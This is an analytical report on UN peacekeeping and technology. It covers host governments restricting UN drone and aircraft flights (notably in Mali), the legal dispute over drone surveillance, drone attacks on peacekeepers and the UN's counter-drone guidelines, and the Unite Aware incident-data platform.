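Most of the harm that Sharland and colleagues describe fell on peacekeepers. Without aircraft to check the road for bombs, some contingents in Mali refused to move, and each convoy needed its own negotiation. A surveillance unit that a member State had pledged for Timbuktu in 2020 never deployed, because the mission was still waiting for permission to build air facilities on five hectares of land. Pilots must make a certain number of night or instrument landings to stay qualified, so a long flight ban can leave a mission with pilots who are no longer allowed to fly.

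The Central African Republic also restricted flights, including the night flights that the UN mission there, MINUSCA, needed to evacuate casualties. The UN aims to give a wounded peacekeeper first aid within ten minutes, advanced care within an hour and surgery within two. Sharland and colleagues link the deaths of two Bangladeshi peacekeepers in October 2022 directly to the mission's inability to launch an aircraft in time. The Secretary-General asked the government to lift the ban, and in December it allowed night flights for medical evacuation and for support to national forces. The Council then urged the parties to let the mission move "by air and at night".

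The report, funded by the Australian defence department, draws on interviews with peacekeepers and officials and on a workshop in New York. It does not count refused flights across missions, so its claim that obstruction has increased over the past decade rests on cases and testimony. Its evidence on civilians is weaker than its evidence on peacekeepers. It argues that a government can ground aircraft to hide abuses, which is plausible in Mali, but it does not identify an attack on civilians that a refused flight would have prevented. Such a case would be hard to prove without the information the flight might have collected.

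### Moura and the charge of espionage

In late March 2022, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters surrounded and occupied Moura, a market village in central Mali. The army announced that it had killed 203 "terrorists". In May 2023 the UN human rights office reported that at least 500 people had been killed, most of them executed after capture. Its investigators relied on interviews, forensic sources and satellite images because the Malian authorities had not let them visit Moura.

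The government called the report biased. It said that the investigators had obtained satellite images of Moura without its permission or knowledge, and it announced a judicial investigation into espionage.

The charge is legally weak. A State's sovereignty covers its airspace but not the orbits above it, and States have long accepted that satellites may pass over their territory. The General Assembly's 1986 principles on remote sensing do not require the consent of the country being imaged, although they concern natural resources, land use and the environment rather than evidence of killings. Buying satellite images also falls outside the UN's own definition of clandestine collection, since it is lawful and the open-source guidelines allow it. The human rights office also disclosed that it had used images, which a spy would be unlikely to do.

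The charge still mattered politically. Mali's government had blocked investigators on the ground and drones in the air, but it learned that it could not block a satellite and that a mission it allowed into the country could help document crimes by its army. Three months before the report appeared, it had expelled MINUSMA's human rights chief, Guillaume Ngefa.

An espionage case posed little threat to UN staff, who had immunity, but Malians who had spoken to the investigators were not protected. A prosecutor looking for accomplices would start with those Malians, and anyone in another village who was thinking of talking to the UN could see the risk.

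### The end of the mission

On 16 June 2023 Mali's foreign minister, Abdoulaye Diop, told the Security Council that the mission must leave without delay. Two weeks later the Council ended the mandate in resolution 2690 and gave the mission six months to withdraw. The Council could in theory have kept a force there without Mali's consent, but no troop-contributing country would have wanted its soldiers to have to fight to reach their own bases.

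The withdrawal depended on the same permissions as the flights. In the autumn the authorities held up the trucks due to collect equipment from the northern bases, while the army and northern armed groups fought over the places the peacekeepers were leaving. At several bases the peacekeepers destroyed vehicles, generators and ammunition they could not carry away. They left Kidal at the end of October, ahead of schedule. Armed groups took over the base, and the army captured the town two weeks later. The mission completed its withdrawal on 31 December 2023 and then wound up its contracts and property.

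What happened to the mission's data is much less clear, and it still matters to villagers who appear in the footage and witnesses named in reports. A 1946 convention makes the UN's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are, so Mali had no right to seize them. The UN's retention rules applied to the mission's records, but public accounts of the withdrawal deal mainly with trucks, bases and ammunition. They do not establish which drone images the UN kept, which it destroyed and which stayed on the computers of the contingents that had recorded them.

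### Does freedom of movement cover a drone?

Each side has a respectable legal argument. The UN's runs as follows:

1. In the status-of-forces agreement, the host State promised the mission's aircraft freedom of movement throughout the country.
2. A drone is an aircraft. The UN and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, both treat it as one.
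3. The model agreement of 1990 requires the mission to coordinate large movements with the government. Coordination is less than permission, and one drone is not a large movement.
4. The Council gave the mission tasks, such as protecting civilians, that it cannot carry out blind. Freedom to move must therefore include freedom to look, as it always has for patrols.

On this view, the government may ask for a flight plan and object on safety grounds, but it may not refuse a flight because of what the camera would record.

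A host government can argue from different premises:

1. A State has complete and exclusive sovereignty over its airspace, so a treaty limits that sovereignty only if it does so clearly.
2. The agreement gives aircraft a right to move. The 1990 model has no clause on airborne sensors, recordings or aircraft without a crew.
3. The agreement also obliges the mission to respect local law. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, a State may restrict aerial photography, and pilotless aircraft need its special authorisation.
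4. A government that agreed to a mission agreed to the mission that the UN had described. A new surveillance system needs a new agreement.

It follows that a drone flight needs permission, which the government may refuse.

The Chicago Convention supports the government's case less than it seems to. Amonson points out that it does not apply to military operations, and most large UN drones fly for a military force. These drones still need permission, however, because the same convention bars military aircraft from another State's territory without authorisation "by special agreement or otherwise". The status-of-forces agreement may well be that special agreement, in which case the dispute again depends on what its wording covers.

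The mission's duty to respect local law also gives the host State only limited power to restrict it. A State may not use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty, so a government that has promised free movement in a treaty cannot cancel that promise with an aviation decree. It can apply ordinary safety rules, which help prevent accidents like the one in October 2006, when a surveillance drone crashed in Congo, killing one person and injuring two.

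The hardest disagreement is over whether a mission's freedom of movement includes the right to observe. The UN can cite the case of Eritrea, which in October 2005 banned the helicopters that a UN mission used to monitor its border with Ethiopia. The Security Council demanded in resolution 1640 that Eritrea reverse the ban. The helicopters were there largely to observe, and the Council plainly thought that the mission was entitled to fly them. If a helicopter crew may observe from the air, it is not obvious why a drone with a camera should need a separate treaty.

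A government can reply that drone surveillance differs in practice from observation by helicopter. An observer in a helicopter passes a barracks in a minute and writes a note. A Heron drone can circle the same barracks all day and produce a recording that anyone with access can copy. Amonson accepts that the amount of data may differ but regards the missions as essentially the same. That understates the change, since the long flights and recordings made drones attractive to the UN.

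The UN's own conduct has also weakened its argument that it needs no permission to fly drones. When parties to a treaty disagree about its meaning, lawyers look at how the parties have applied it. In 2013 the UN's peacekeeping chief said that drones in Congo would fly only with the express permission of the States concerned, and in 2015 the UN did not treat South Sudan's 2011 agreement as settling whether it needed permission there.

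On the text alone, the UN has the better argument when a drone flies a notified route on a mandated task. The government's argument becomes stronger when a contingent's home country can see the images, because the host made no commitments to that country. No court has settled the point. The model agreement provides for arbitration, but missions usually protest by diplomatic note and report the violation to the Council. A tribunal might take years to rule, and the government can meanwhile hold up visas, fuel and food convoys.

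### The rules that apply now

The UN's current guidance leaves a mission little room to fly unmanned aircraft against a government's wishes. *Rules and Regulations for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an undated UN guide for field staff, requires an operation to comply at the same time with UN rules, ICAO rules, the host nation's laws, and the particular mission's agreements and rules of engagement. National aviation rules "always apply" and missions must always respect local airspace sovereignty, so a mission cannot fly without authorization.

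All four sets of rules apply together, so the strictest one prevails. A small drone that meets every UN and ICAO standard still cannot take off if national law forbids it. The guide does not list the status-of-forces agreement among its sources of rules. It lists the UN's agreements with troop-contributing countries and the UN's specifications for their units under "mission-specific" documents. A pilot who followed the guide would therefore treat a host State's refusal as final, and only the mission's lawyers and leaders would be likely to contest it.

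The guide covers small drones, up to the "mini" class, including those that contractors and civilian staff fly. By default, pilots must keep the aircraft in sight and below about 120 metres, and they need extra authorisation to fly at night. Larger aircraft such as the Heron come under the UN's general aviation rules.

One named remote pilot answers for the safety and compliance of each drone flight, the chief aviation officer coordinates the airspace, and the head of mission has overall responsibility. Inspectors check the drones within a month of arrival and at least every six months after that. No comparable chain of people has to answer if an aviation official ignores a flight request and a village then burns.

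The Special Committee's drone requirement of March 2026 points in the same direction. The published UN report calls for "necessary authorization and clearance from host States". Few governments will read "necessary" as limiting this to permission the law already demands, though a mission's lawyer could argue that it does. If a flight carrying blood for a wounded soldier needs clearance, a surveillance flight can hardly need less.

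The Committee's recommendations are not binding and cannot amend a treaty, but they record what member States, including most hosts and most troop contributors, were willing to accept by consensus. In the same report, the Committee also calls on host States to remove "administrative, regulatory and operational impediments" to the deployment of UN personnel and equipment. It wants disputes resolved through dialogue but does not say what a mission should do if its host refuses to talk.

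Requiring a mission to give notice of drone flights, rather than request permission, may matter more than any of this wording. The Central African Republic suspended MINUSCA's drones after an uncrewed aircraft attacked a helicopter, and later lifted the suspension and adopted a notification system, according to Sharland and colleagues. Under an ordinary notification system, the mission announces a flight and goes ahead unless the government objects. Under Mali's system, the drone stayed on the ground if a request went unanswered. A government can refuse flights under either system, but with notification it has to do so openly, which gives the mission and the Council a refusal to contest.

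### Settling drone flights in a ceasefire

A status-of-forces agreement is only between the UN and the government, but a ceasefire can also include armed groups. Its negotiators can discuss drones before anyone has a reason to hide something from the aircraft. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on 23 November 2026, studies this approach. It identifies the problems that drones cause for ceasefires and sets out practical options for mediators, negotiators and the bodies that monitor compliance.

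Drones create two problems for the people who draft a ceasefire. The parties may use their own to scout or attack, so the text has to establish whether a reconnaissance flight is a violation. The monitors may need drones to find out who broke the truce, so the text also has to protect their flights. A ban on all drones would solve the first problem but would also stop the monitors from using them.

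The Minsk memorandum of September 2014 banned combat aircraft and foreign drones from the ceasefire zone in eastern Ukraine but exempted drones operated by the monitoring mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). This gave the monitors an explicit permission that no UN mission had obtained from South Sudan. The OSCE's drones were still jammed and shot at for years, and the monitors could report the interference but not stop it.

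Drones are only one of the available tools. UNIDIR's *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (Grand-Clément, 2022) explains the strengths and limits of each tool. In a shorter article, Grand-Clément (2022) gives the example of the UN force in Cyprus, which has watched the buffer zone with cameras and motion sensors. A fixed camera sees far less than a drone, but both sides know where it points, so a commander can accept it without wondering what else it is filming.

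For a mission like MINUSMA, a ceasefire clause granting the right to fly would also need to specify the areas covered, the notice period, what happens if nobody replies to a notice, and who receives the pictures. Giving the pictures to every party at once would make it harder to accuse the monitors of spying for one side, but it could also show each party where its enemies and their families were. Jihadist groups, which killed many of MINUSMA's peacekeepers, were not parties to the 2015 peace agreement between the government and the northern armed groups, so no clause in it could have bound them.

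## Hostile drones and the 2025 counter-drone guidelines

Refusing flight clearances grounded the UN's drones but did not stop armed groups and foreign armies from flying drones over UN troops. According to a paper on counter-drone equipment from the United Nations (2026), hostile uses of drones include spying, attacks, smuggling, propaganda and disrupting air operations. The paper lists the missions in Mali, Congo and Abyei among those that have faced such threats. In July 2025 the UN issued guidelines on countering drones, which can range from detecting a drone to jamming its signals or shooting it down. Five months later, drones killed six peacekeepers in Sudan.

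### Kadugli, December 2025

The UN force in Abyei, UNISFA, also supports the Joint Border Verification and Monitoring Mechanism, through which Sudan and South Sudan agreed to monitor a demilitarised zone along their border. The mechanism had its headquarters and logistics base in Kadugli, the capital of Sudan's South Kordofan state. By 2025 the region was a front in the war between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Sudan had closed its airspace, which ended the mechanism's aerial monitoring, and UNISFA began reducing its presence in Kadugli in August, according to Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

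On 13 December 2025 a series of drone strikes hit the base, killing six peacekeepers from Bangladesh and injuring nine. UNISFA closed the base eight days later, and by early March 2026 it had given up its last two monitoring sites on the border. The Secretary-General's report *Situation in Abyei* (United Nations, 2026) calls this the first complete suspension of the mechanism's physical presence since its creation. The report attributes the last site's closure to drones in one paragraph and to nearby clashes between South Sudan's army and opposition fighters in another. Drones clearly ended the UN's presence in Kadugli, but they may not explain the whole withdrawal.

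Nobody has publicly proved who launched the attack. Sudan's army blamed the RSF, which denied it. The Secretary-General's report does not identify the attacker, but it describes the RSF's growing use of drones as a persistent risk to the staff at Kadugli, and the RSF and an allied rebel group were besieging the town at the time. The RSF is the most likely suspect, though a court would need better evidence than motive and means. Wreckage might provide some, and the UN's technical intelligence guidelines allow it to be used as evidence. But UNISFA handed security at the compound to the South Kordofan authorities when it left, so later access to the site depends on one side in the war.

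In a statement on 21 December, the Security Council's members demanded accountability without delay and warned that attacks on peacekeepers may be war crimes, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They also called on host authorities to support the safety of UN staff and premises. UNISFA left Kadugli because Sudan could not do this there.

### Amiet market, October 2026

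On 19 October 2026 drones struck Amiet market, Abyei's main trading centre and a transit point for more than 49,000 people who had fled the war in Sudan. According to Global Issues, Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the Security Council that these were the first such attacks inside Abyei. He said at least 30 people were killed and about 59 injured, and that peacekeepers were still checking whether more had died.

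Local officials gave a much higher figure, which rose from 73 to 153 within two days, with many people still missing and about 8,000 displaced, according to allAfrica's *'Many Still Missing' As Abyei Market Drone Strike Toll Rises* (2026). Lacroix spoke of dozens displaced. The strike hit a fuel depot, according to ABC News' *Drone strike on a market in disputed African region of Abyei* (2026). A fuel fire can make bodies hard to find and identify, and nobody may have had a list of the people passing through the market, so the UN's figure is best read as a minimum.

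The attacker is unknown here too. The head of Sudan's committee on Abyei asked UNISFA to investigate, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Official Asks UN to Probe Abyei Attack* (2026), and the UN's envoy for the Horn of Africa, Guang Cong, called for a prompt and independent inquiry. Both sides in Sudan's war fly attack drones. The RSF had people in the market, according to the Secretary-General's May report, so either the RSF or its enemies could have targeted it.

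Lacroix asked the Council for stronger protection for peacekeepers against aerial threats. This would have done little for the traders at Amiet, because a counter-drone system covers a limited area and missions will usually put the first one around their own camp. A mission mandated to protect civilians will have to explain that choice to the civilians outside it.

### Grenades and a downed drone in Lebanon

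In southern Lebanon it was usually clear whose drones were involved. UNIFIL, the UN force there, reported that on 2 September 2025 Israeli drones dropped four grenades close to peacekeepers who were clearing roadblocks near the border. One landed within 20 metres of them. On 11 October another grenade exploded near a UN position in Kfar Kila and slightly injured a peacekeeper.

UNIFIL reported that on 26 October, also near Kfar Kila, an Israeli drone flew aggressively over a patrol and the peacekeepers used defensive countermeasures to "neutralize" it. It said a second drone later dropped a grenade near the patrol and an Israeli tank fired towards the peacekeepers, injuring no one. The Israeli military replied that the first drone had been on a routine intelligence flight and threatened no one. It said its troops had dropped a grenade towards where the drone fell, and denied firing at the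 peacekeepers.

The two sides agreed that peacekeepers had brought down a drone that had not yet attacked anyone, but disagreed about whether its behaviour justified this. A drone filming a patrol may only be recording it, or may be helping a tank aim at it, and the patrol has little time to work out which.

### What counts as a threat

The guidelines classify drones by type and features. The UN's January 2026 paper on equipment concentrates on Class I drones, the micro, mini and small aircraft that weigh less than 150 kilograms in the usual military classification. It covers "kinetic and non-kinetic" threats, so an unarmed drone can count as a threat. In his report on Abyei, the Secretary-General was concerned with the RSF's long-range strikes. Drones that fly long distances with a heavy warhead can exceed Class I, so a base with all the equipment the paper envisages could still be vulnerable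 to them.

Troops cannot tell from a drone's size whether it is hostile. Under the UN's general rules on force, they may respond to a hostile act, such as a dropped grenade, or to hostile intent, which requires a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent. Surveillance alone will not usually show hostile intent, but it might if drones have repeatedly appeared over a base shortly before mortar fire. The drone could also belong to a civilian, such as a wedding photographer, and shooting it down may injure people below.

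### Who may order detection and interference

Detecting a drone collects information, so the 2019 peacekeeping-intelligence policy is relevant to it and the head of mission is responsible. Interfering with a drone requires more authority because it affects someone else's aircraft. Troops may do it only within their rules of engagement. Headquarters approves these instructions on the use of force for each mission, and the force commander must enforce them. Guidelines rank below the rules of engagement, the mandate and the status-of-forces agreement, and cannot expand any of them.

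An officer at a remote base may have less than a minute to decide how to respond to a drone. Mission leaders therefore need to settle in advance which steps that officer may take alone and which require a call to the sector or the force commander. Troops keep the right to defend themselves and don't need to call headquarters when a drone is diving at their camp.

Jamming is harder to classify than shooting because it fires nothing, yet a drone that loses its signal may fall on a house or release what it is carrying. Commanders would do well to treat jamming as a use of force, because they would then have to consider whether it is necessary and proportionate and who is underneath. The opposing argument is that jamming is often the mildest way to stop an attack, and that too many conditions would lead soldiers to shoot instead. Clear standing orders for a few likely situations would largely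 answer this objection.

### Drones flown by companies and security partners

Several governments that host missions have brought in foreign companies or allied troops to fight beside their own armies, as Mali did with Wagner. The 2025 guidelines treat drones flown by a host State's private military companies or security partners as State drones.

There are good legal grounds for treating a contractor's drone as the State's when it works for the army. A State is responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and the Chicago Convention classes aircraft in military, customs or police service as State aircraft. A company drone that scouts for an army brigade is doing military work, whoever employs the pilot. There is also a practical reason, because peacekeepers who shot down such a drone as though it belonged to bandits could end up in a confrontation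 with the army that controls the airport and the fuel depot.

The rule can also work against the government, which cannot easily disown a contractor whose drone harasses a patrol. The mission can protest to the foreign ministry as it would if a soldier had flown the drone. But the rule gives a company outside military discipline the careful treatment that the UN gives a national army, and a government could claim a friendly militia's drones as its own after an incident. Peacekeepers may not be able to check such a claim while the drone is in the air.

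A drone attack is not lawful just because the drone belongs to a State. Missions with a mandate to protect civilians must protect them from any attacker, including the host State's army, and peacekeepers may defend themselves against that army. In practice, a commander who knows that a drone belongs to the host State will probably telephone first and fire only as a last resort.

### Asking the host for permission to jam

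Counter-drone equipment depends on the host State's cooperation even more than the UN's own drones do, because it uses the State's radio spectrum and stops other people's aircraft in the State's airspace.

Under the 1990 model status-of-forces agreement, a mission decides the frequencies for its own radio network in cooperation with the government. This does not imply a right to jam frequencies that others are using. Jamming may also disrupt telephones, ambulance radios or an airliner's satellite navigation. Governments have treaty duties to prevent harmful interference, and many allow only the State to jam. A mission also cannot infer from its right to fly across a country that it may stop others from flying there.

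A mission can reply that the host promised to protect UN premises. A State that cannot keep drones off a UN base, as Sudan could not in Kadugli, has a weak case for denying the base counter-drone equipment. But an army at war will know that the same equipment can track and bring down its own drones. It may suspect that the UN will warn the other side, or that troops from a rival country are operating the sensors.

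The hardest case arises when the drone belongs to the host state. For example, an army drone might follow a UN patrol towards a village where soldiers have been killing people. If the mission needs approval each time it uses its jammer, it has to ask the army for permission to jam the army's own drone. The mission could avoid this by negotiating general permission in the status-of-forces agreement, or a supplement to it, before the equipment arrives. That permission would be most useful if it specified the frequencies, the areas around UN bases, and an officer on each side who can be reached at night.

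Sudan and South Sudan both claim Abyei, so it is unclear who could give such permission. South Sudan's government took up to two months, instead of the usual three weeks, to process tax exemptions for UNISFA's supplies, and the mission's fuel stocks ran low, according to the Secretary-General's May report. Approval for a jammer could take at least as long. The RSF controls parts of the north but has no status in the agreements, and UNISFA has told residents that it deals with the two governments. Sharing flight times with the RSF might prevent a fatal mistake, but the governments could see it as recognition of the RSF.

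### What a detector records about everyone else

A system that detects hostile drones has to monitor all drones. Radar records the path of anything that flies past. Radio receivers pick up the link between a drone and its controller, and with some drone models they can also read the serial number and the pilot's position. In an ordinary week near a UN base, these records might cover a farmer checking a flooded field, an aid agency mapping a camp and a journalist filming a burned village.

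The journalist has the most to fear, because a log that places the pilot on a certain hillside at a certain time could lead soldiers to the only person with pictures of what they did. The UN's 2022 guidelines on sharing intelligence would require an assessment before the log went to the army. But those guidelines were written for deliberate transfers. They would not help if the detection system belonged to a contingent whose home government also received the feed, or if the host insisted on a shared screen as a condition of allowing the system.

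Host armies have a corresponding worry, because the same log shows when and where their own drones took off. This resembles South Sudan's objection to photographs of its military sites. A receiver sends out no signal, so it disrupts the radio spectrum less than jamming does, but a government might not know that it was running. That makes secrecy easier and later discovery more damaging to trust.

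Deleting the tracks of apparently harmless drones after a few days would protect lawful pilots, but it could also destroy evidence, since investigators may learn only weeks later that a village on a drone's path was bombed. A workable compromise is to erase routine records quickly, keep those linked to a reported incident, and restrict access to the pilot's position more tightly than access to the drone's path. The mission should also tell local people and aid agencies that it uses drone-detection equipment, even if it keeps the sensors' locations secret.

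### A framework in New York and a course in Xi'an

In March 2026 the Special Committee encouraged the Secretariat to keep applying the 2025 guidelines, update them in consultation with member States and improve procedures in the field. It also encouraged the Secretariat to start developing a counter-drone framework for peacekeeping and asked for a briefing on progress before the Committee's next session. The United Nations report sets no deadline for finishing this work and does not specify what the framework would add to the guidelines.

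The paragraph on counter-drone work does not mention host-State consent, but the report insists on host clearance and sovereignty elsewhere, so the omission is probably not a concession. A framework would be a sensible place to settle the question of consent, along with who pays for the equipment and who owns its data. The Committee also asked for better fortifications and for missions to plan for emergency shelters, neither of which requires radio frequencies.

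Political interest has grown since then. The Secretary-General's July review of peace operations made closing the technology gap a priority, and an informal Security Council expert group on technology first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

Training has moved faster than the framework. In autumn 2026, China's defence ministry and the air force's engineering university ran a three-week peacekeeping drone course in Xi'an for trainees from China, the UN and eight countries, including Algeria, Malaysia and South Africa. Lu (2026), in *China trains peacekeepers from developing countries in drone ops*, reports that the course included a module on countering drones for the first time, at the UN's request. The 31 topics also covered the principles for using drones in peacekeeping, command and safety. *UN peacekeeping drone training course held in China*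 (China Military Online, 2026) reports that trainees in the final drill used drones, ground robots and counter-drone systems for tasks such as putting out fires, delivering medicine and watching low-altitude airspace.

Both accounts come from Chinese state media, and neither includes evidence of how well the trainees performed. The choice of trainees still makes sense, because many of the armies that supply peacekeepers have little experience with drones. Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping told Lu that China might also provide equipment in future. If China or any other government did, the UN would have to determine, before switching the system on beside a host army's airfield, who could maintain it remotely and read its logs.

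## Unite Aware and the shared incident database

In 2015, UN missions began recording incidents in a shared database called SAGE (the Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise), which covers events as different as drone strikes on UN bases, cattle raids and street protests. Before then, each office described events in its own way in written reports, which were hard to count or map. Since 2017 the UN has been combining SAGE with patrol plans, live tracking, maps and charts in a platform called Unite Aware. Mission leaders can now see on one screen most of what their staff have recorded. Attacks that nobody reported are still missing, so a district with few marks on the map can look more peaceful than it is.

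### What an entry contains

A SAGE entry records the type of incident, when and where it happened, who took part, who was killed or hurt, and how the mission learned of it. Besides armed attacks, the types include troop movements, hijackings, abductions, protests and rising tensions, according to the technology blog of ZIF, a German centre for peace operations. In *New Technologies and the Protection of Civilians in UN Peace Operations*, a study for the International Peace Institute, Sarfati (2023) says that after an attack missions should also record the victims' sex, age and community and any details about the attackers. Those details can help an analyst tell a robbery from a campaign against one ethnic group.

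Every part of a mission can report incidents, directly or through the JOC, which looks after the database. The JOC, the military and the police can open confidential information, such as the personal data of people involved in an incident, but other staff need extra authorisation. *Responsible Management and Use of Data in UN Peace Operations* (Oksamytna, 2023), a companion study for the same institute, describes these limits. The UN's 2024 data protection policy adds rules on such personal data.

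Consistent entries let staff answer questions that would be hard to answer from a folder of reports. The mission in Mali built a dashboard on violence against civilians that took new data from SAGE three times a day. Staff used it to check whether civilians suffered more violence when one contingent of troops replaced another, and found no link. This was a sensible test, but if newly arrived soldiers reported less than the ones they replaced, the data might not have shown a real rise in violence.

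*Situational Awareness and Unite Aware (UA) Platform for UNMO* (2025), a United Nations training lesson for military observers, describes the four main parts of Unite Aware. SAGE stores the incidents. Patrol Plans stores each patrol's departure time, route, stopping points, members and vehicles, and later its report and photographs. Maps uses data from both and from other sources, and Dashboards turns the stored data into charts and regular reports. The platform can also show the live positions of vehicles, aircraft and staff, and live video from fixed cameras and drones.

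### An attack on a market road

In an invented example, two military observers visit a village on a Thursday. Residents tell them that gunmen on motorcycles attacked herders at about four the previous afternoon, on a road six kilometres to the north. The gunmen killed two men, wounded a woman and drove off 30 cattle.

The observers' choices affect every chart that later uses the entry. If they enter Thursday's date and the village's coordinates, the attack will appear on the wrong day and in the wrong place. If they choose "cattle theft" as the type, the mission's protection staff may not count the incident. The residents blame a particular armed group, but nobody recognised the men, so the observers enter "unidentified gunmen" and mention the suspicion in the description. They give the source as "residents", without names.

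On Friday a UN police officer in the nearest town talks to a nurse and logs three deaths on the same road. SAGE now shows two attacks and five deaths. A JOC officer notices that the entries are close together in time and place, telephones the police officer and learns that the wounded woman died in hospital. The JOC officer combines the entries into one attack with three deaths.

An analyst then opens the map and finds two cattle thefts on the same road in the past fortnight, both on the day before the weekly market. The analyst adds the patrol routes and sees that no UN patrol has used the road for 19 days. The local commander sends a patrol the next Wednesday, with two vehicles and a stop at the place where the herders died. JOC staff follow the vehicles on their screens, and the patrol leader uploads a report in the evening.

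Without the platform, the analyst would have had to phone several offices to find the same pattern, and might not have thought to. The commander still needed two working vehicles and soldiers willing to drive the road. The patrol plan is also a risk, because a gunman who obtained it would know where to wait. In Mali, attacks disrupted several UN flights even though the mission changed its flight schedule every week. The mission concluded that someone had leaked the schedule, according to Oksamytna.

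### Which mission came first, and who paid

The UN's technology office built Unite Aware with the peacekeeping department and the UN's crisis centre in New York, and launched it in February 2017. The mission in the Central African Republic tested it from 2018 to October 2019. A United Nations event notice calls this pilot successful. Sarfati, who interviewed UN officials, found that staff struggled to fit the platform into their work because the mission had too little training and no dedicated resources, and planners had not thought enough about maintenance. Her account is more convincing, because the UN later had to introduce the platform in the same mission again, with more staff.

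The UN force in Cyprus, UNFICYP, also claims to have been first, reporting in *Action for Peacekeeping* that it received the new capabilities, including a redesigned JOC, in December 2022. The two claims are compatible because the Central African Republic had the first pilot and Cyprus had the first full introduction. Oksamytna dates the Cyprus launch to January 2023, but her source is UNFICYP's article, which was published that month and describes a December launch. Sarfati also mentions a pilot in Congo, which appears to be a mistake because her detailed account names only the Central African Republic and Cyprus.

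India gave $1.64 million to the platform and presented it at UN headquarters on 18 August 2021, while presiding over the Security Council. The platform had already existed for four years, so India is better described as a sponsor of its expansion than as its inventor, although NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that India had developed the software with two UN departments. Protecting civilians was at most a secondary purpose of this money. NDTV gave the project's aims as detecting threats and making UN camps more secure, and Outlook India's *India Will Collaborate With United Nations To Launch Tech Driven Peacekeeping Platform* also stressed peacekeepers' safety.

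From January 2024 to December 2025, a further project supported the platform in Cyprus, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. Its budget was $876,376, less than a tenth of what MONUSCO's first drone contract cost in a single year. In Cyprus, it wrote detailed procedures and began work on software for handling requests to use land in the buffer zone between the island's two sides. The mission in South Sudan received the platform in 2025, with a module made for planning its patrols and getting national authorities to approve them. *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, gave the end of 2025 as the target for the platform in Kosovo, Abyei and Western Sahara.

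The current phase of the Unite Aware rollout runs through 2026 and covers Congo and three smaller missions: the observer groups in Kashmir and the Middle East, and the force on the Golan Heights between Israel and Syria. If the UN has kept to its plans, every peacekeeping mission except the departing force in Lebanon will have the platform by the end of that year.

The United Nations' page for this phase, *Enhancing Situational Awareness in UN Peacekeeping (Phase 2)*, lists the budget as "$ 709,7256", which is not a valid figure. It could mean $7,097,256 with the comma in the wrong place, or $709,725.60 without its decimal point. The smaller figure is much more likely, because the previous phase cost about $440,000 a year and $7.1 million would be a sixteenfold increase at a time when the UN was cutting its missions' budgets.

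### The 2021 strategy

The UN published its *Strategy for the Digital Transformation of UN Peacekeeping* in August 2021, the same month as India's launch event. The heads of three UN departments had started work on it in November 2020. Their staff held more than 100 consultations, commissioned five research papers and asked an outside group to challenge the draft.

The strategy's overall goal is to use digital technology to help missions carry out their mandates and keep peacekeepers safer, while limiting its risks. Secretary-General António Guterres said this needed a change in peacekeeping culture (UN Geneva, 2021). He wanted missions to detect, analyse and deal with threats to civilians, peacekeepers and aid operations in good time.

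One of the twelve principles that UN Peacekeeping lists to guide the strategy covers data protection. It requires missions to follow the UN's rules on confidentiality and privacy, and to use the data they gather "solely for mandate implementation". This would rule out selling data or using it for a member State's private purposes. But a mandate can include supporting the host government's army, so a mission could pass an incident map to that army and still claim to be carrying out its mandate. The 2022 guidelines on sharing intelligence therefore matter more in such a case.

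Another principle is that planners should consult missions throughout and choose technology based on what missions need rather than what suppliers offer. The strategy also warns that technology "will not resolve or compensate for fundamental operational or strategic challenges". Installing the platform will not, for example, make up for a shortage of helicopters.

The first roadmap covered 2022 and 2023. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Strategy for the Digital Transformation of UN Peacekeeping*, a short note on implementation from June 2023, describes three projects. One was to improve missions' awareness of events, mainly through Unite Aware, which was to be piloted in Cyprus and then in the Central African Republic. The others dealt with false information and with soldiers' and police officers' equipment. The department also planned a digital team at headquarters, systems that could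 exchange data, partnerships with outside organisations, and support for staff who wanted to try new ideas.

The plan scheduled much of the data work for after the platform. In October 2025, more than four years after the strategy appeared, the Secretary-General reported progress in mapping what data the missions held. He also reported new courses on data for senior leaders and on artificial intelligence, as well as a network of data staff in the missions.

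Funding makes it harder to follow the principle that missions' needs come first. In 2023 the headquarters team relied mostly on money from outside the UN's regular budgets. Oksamytna warns that such money can favour missions that interest particular governments, as happened in Mali. Even when a donor pays for something a mission has asked for, missions without a sponsor may need it more.

### Tools that arrived before their purpose

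Sarfati's main finding is that the peacekeeping department too often introduces a tool before working out how it might help protect civilians. Whether the tool helps then depends on whether individual staff members have the time and skill to adapt it. She recommends starting with a protection goal and then choosing technology to meet it.

For example, a mission might want its troops to reach a threatened village within two hours. It would need to know who could raise the alarm, which roads were passable and where the nearest vehicles were. Unite Aware could help with the roads and vehicles, but a radio in the village and fuel at the base might help more. A mission that started with what the software could do, rather than with a goal like this, would be more likely to build a chart of last month's attacks.

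The early-warning app that missions in Congo and Mali used with SAGE could alert the relevant offices to an incident and ask them to recommend action. But each alert first had to pass through many layers, and frequent troop rotations made training burdensome. Some also worried about whether peacekeepers would be held accountable for failing to respond, though accountability is a good reason to keep such a record. Sarfati concludes that the app did not live up to its promise.

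A reasonable argument for building a general platform first is that nobody can list in advance every question that shared data might answer. In Cyprus, the data showed that more people entered the buffer zone during certain farming seasons, and the mission and others made plans to reduce tension in the following season. UNFICYP's head also began using charts from the platform in decisions, and the Secretary-General's July 2023 report to the Security Council included the platform's incident counts.

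But Cyprus is an easy place for such a system. The buffer zone is small and has cameras, the ceasefire has held for decades and the internet works. Unite Aware needs a fast connection, but in early 2023 only 7 per cent of people in South Sudan used the internet. A UN official told Sarfati that the platform was "not a capability" by itself and would depend on everything around it to work.

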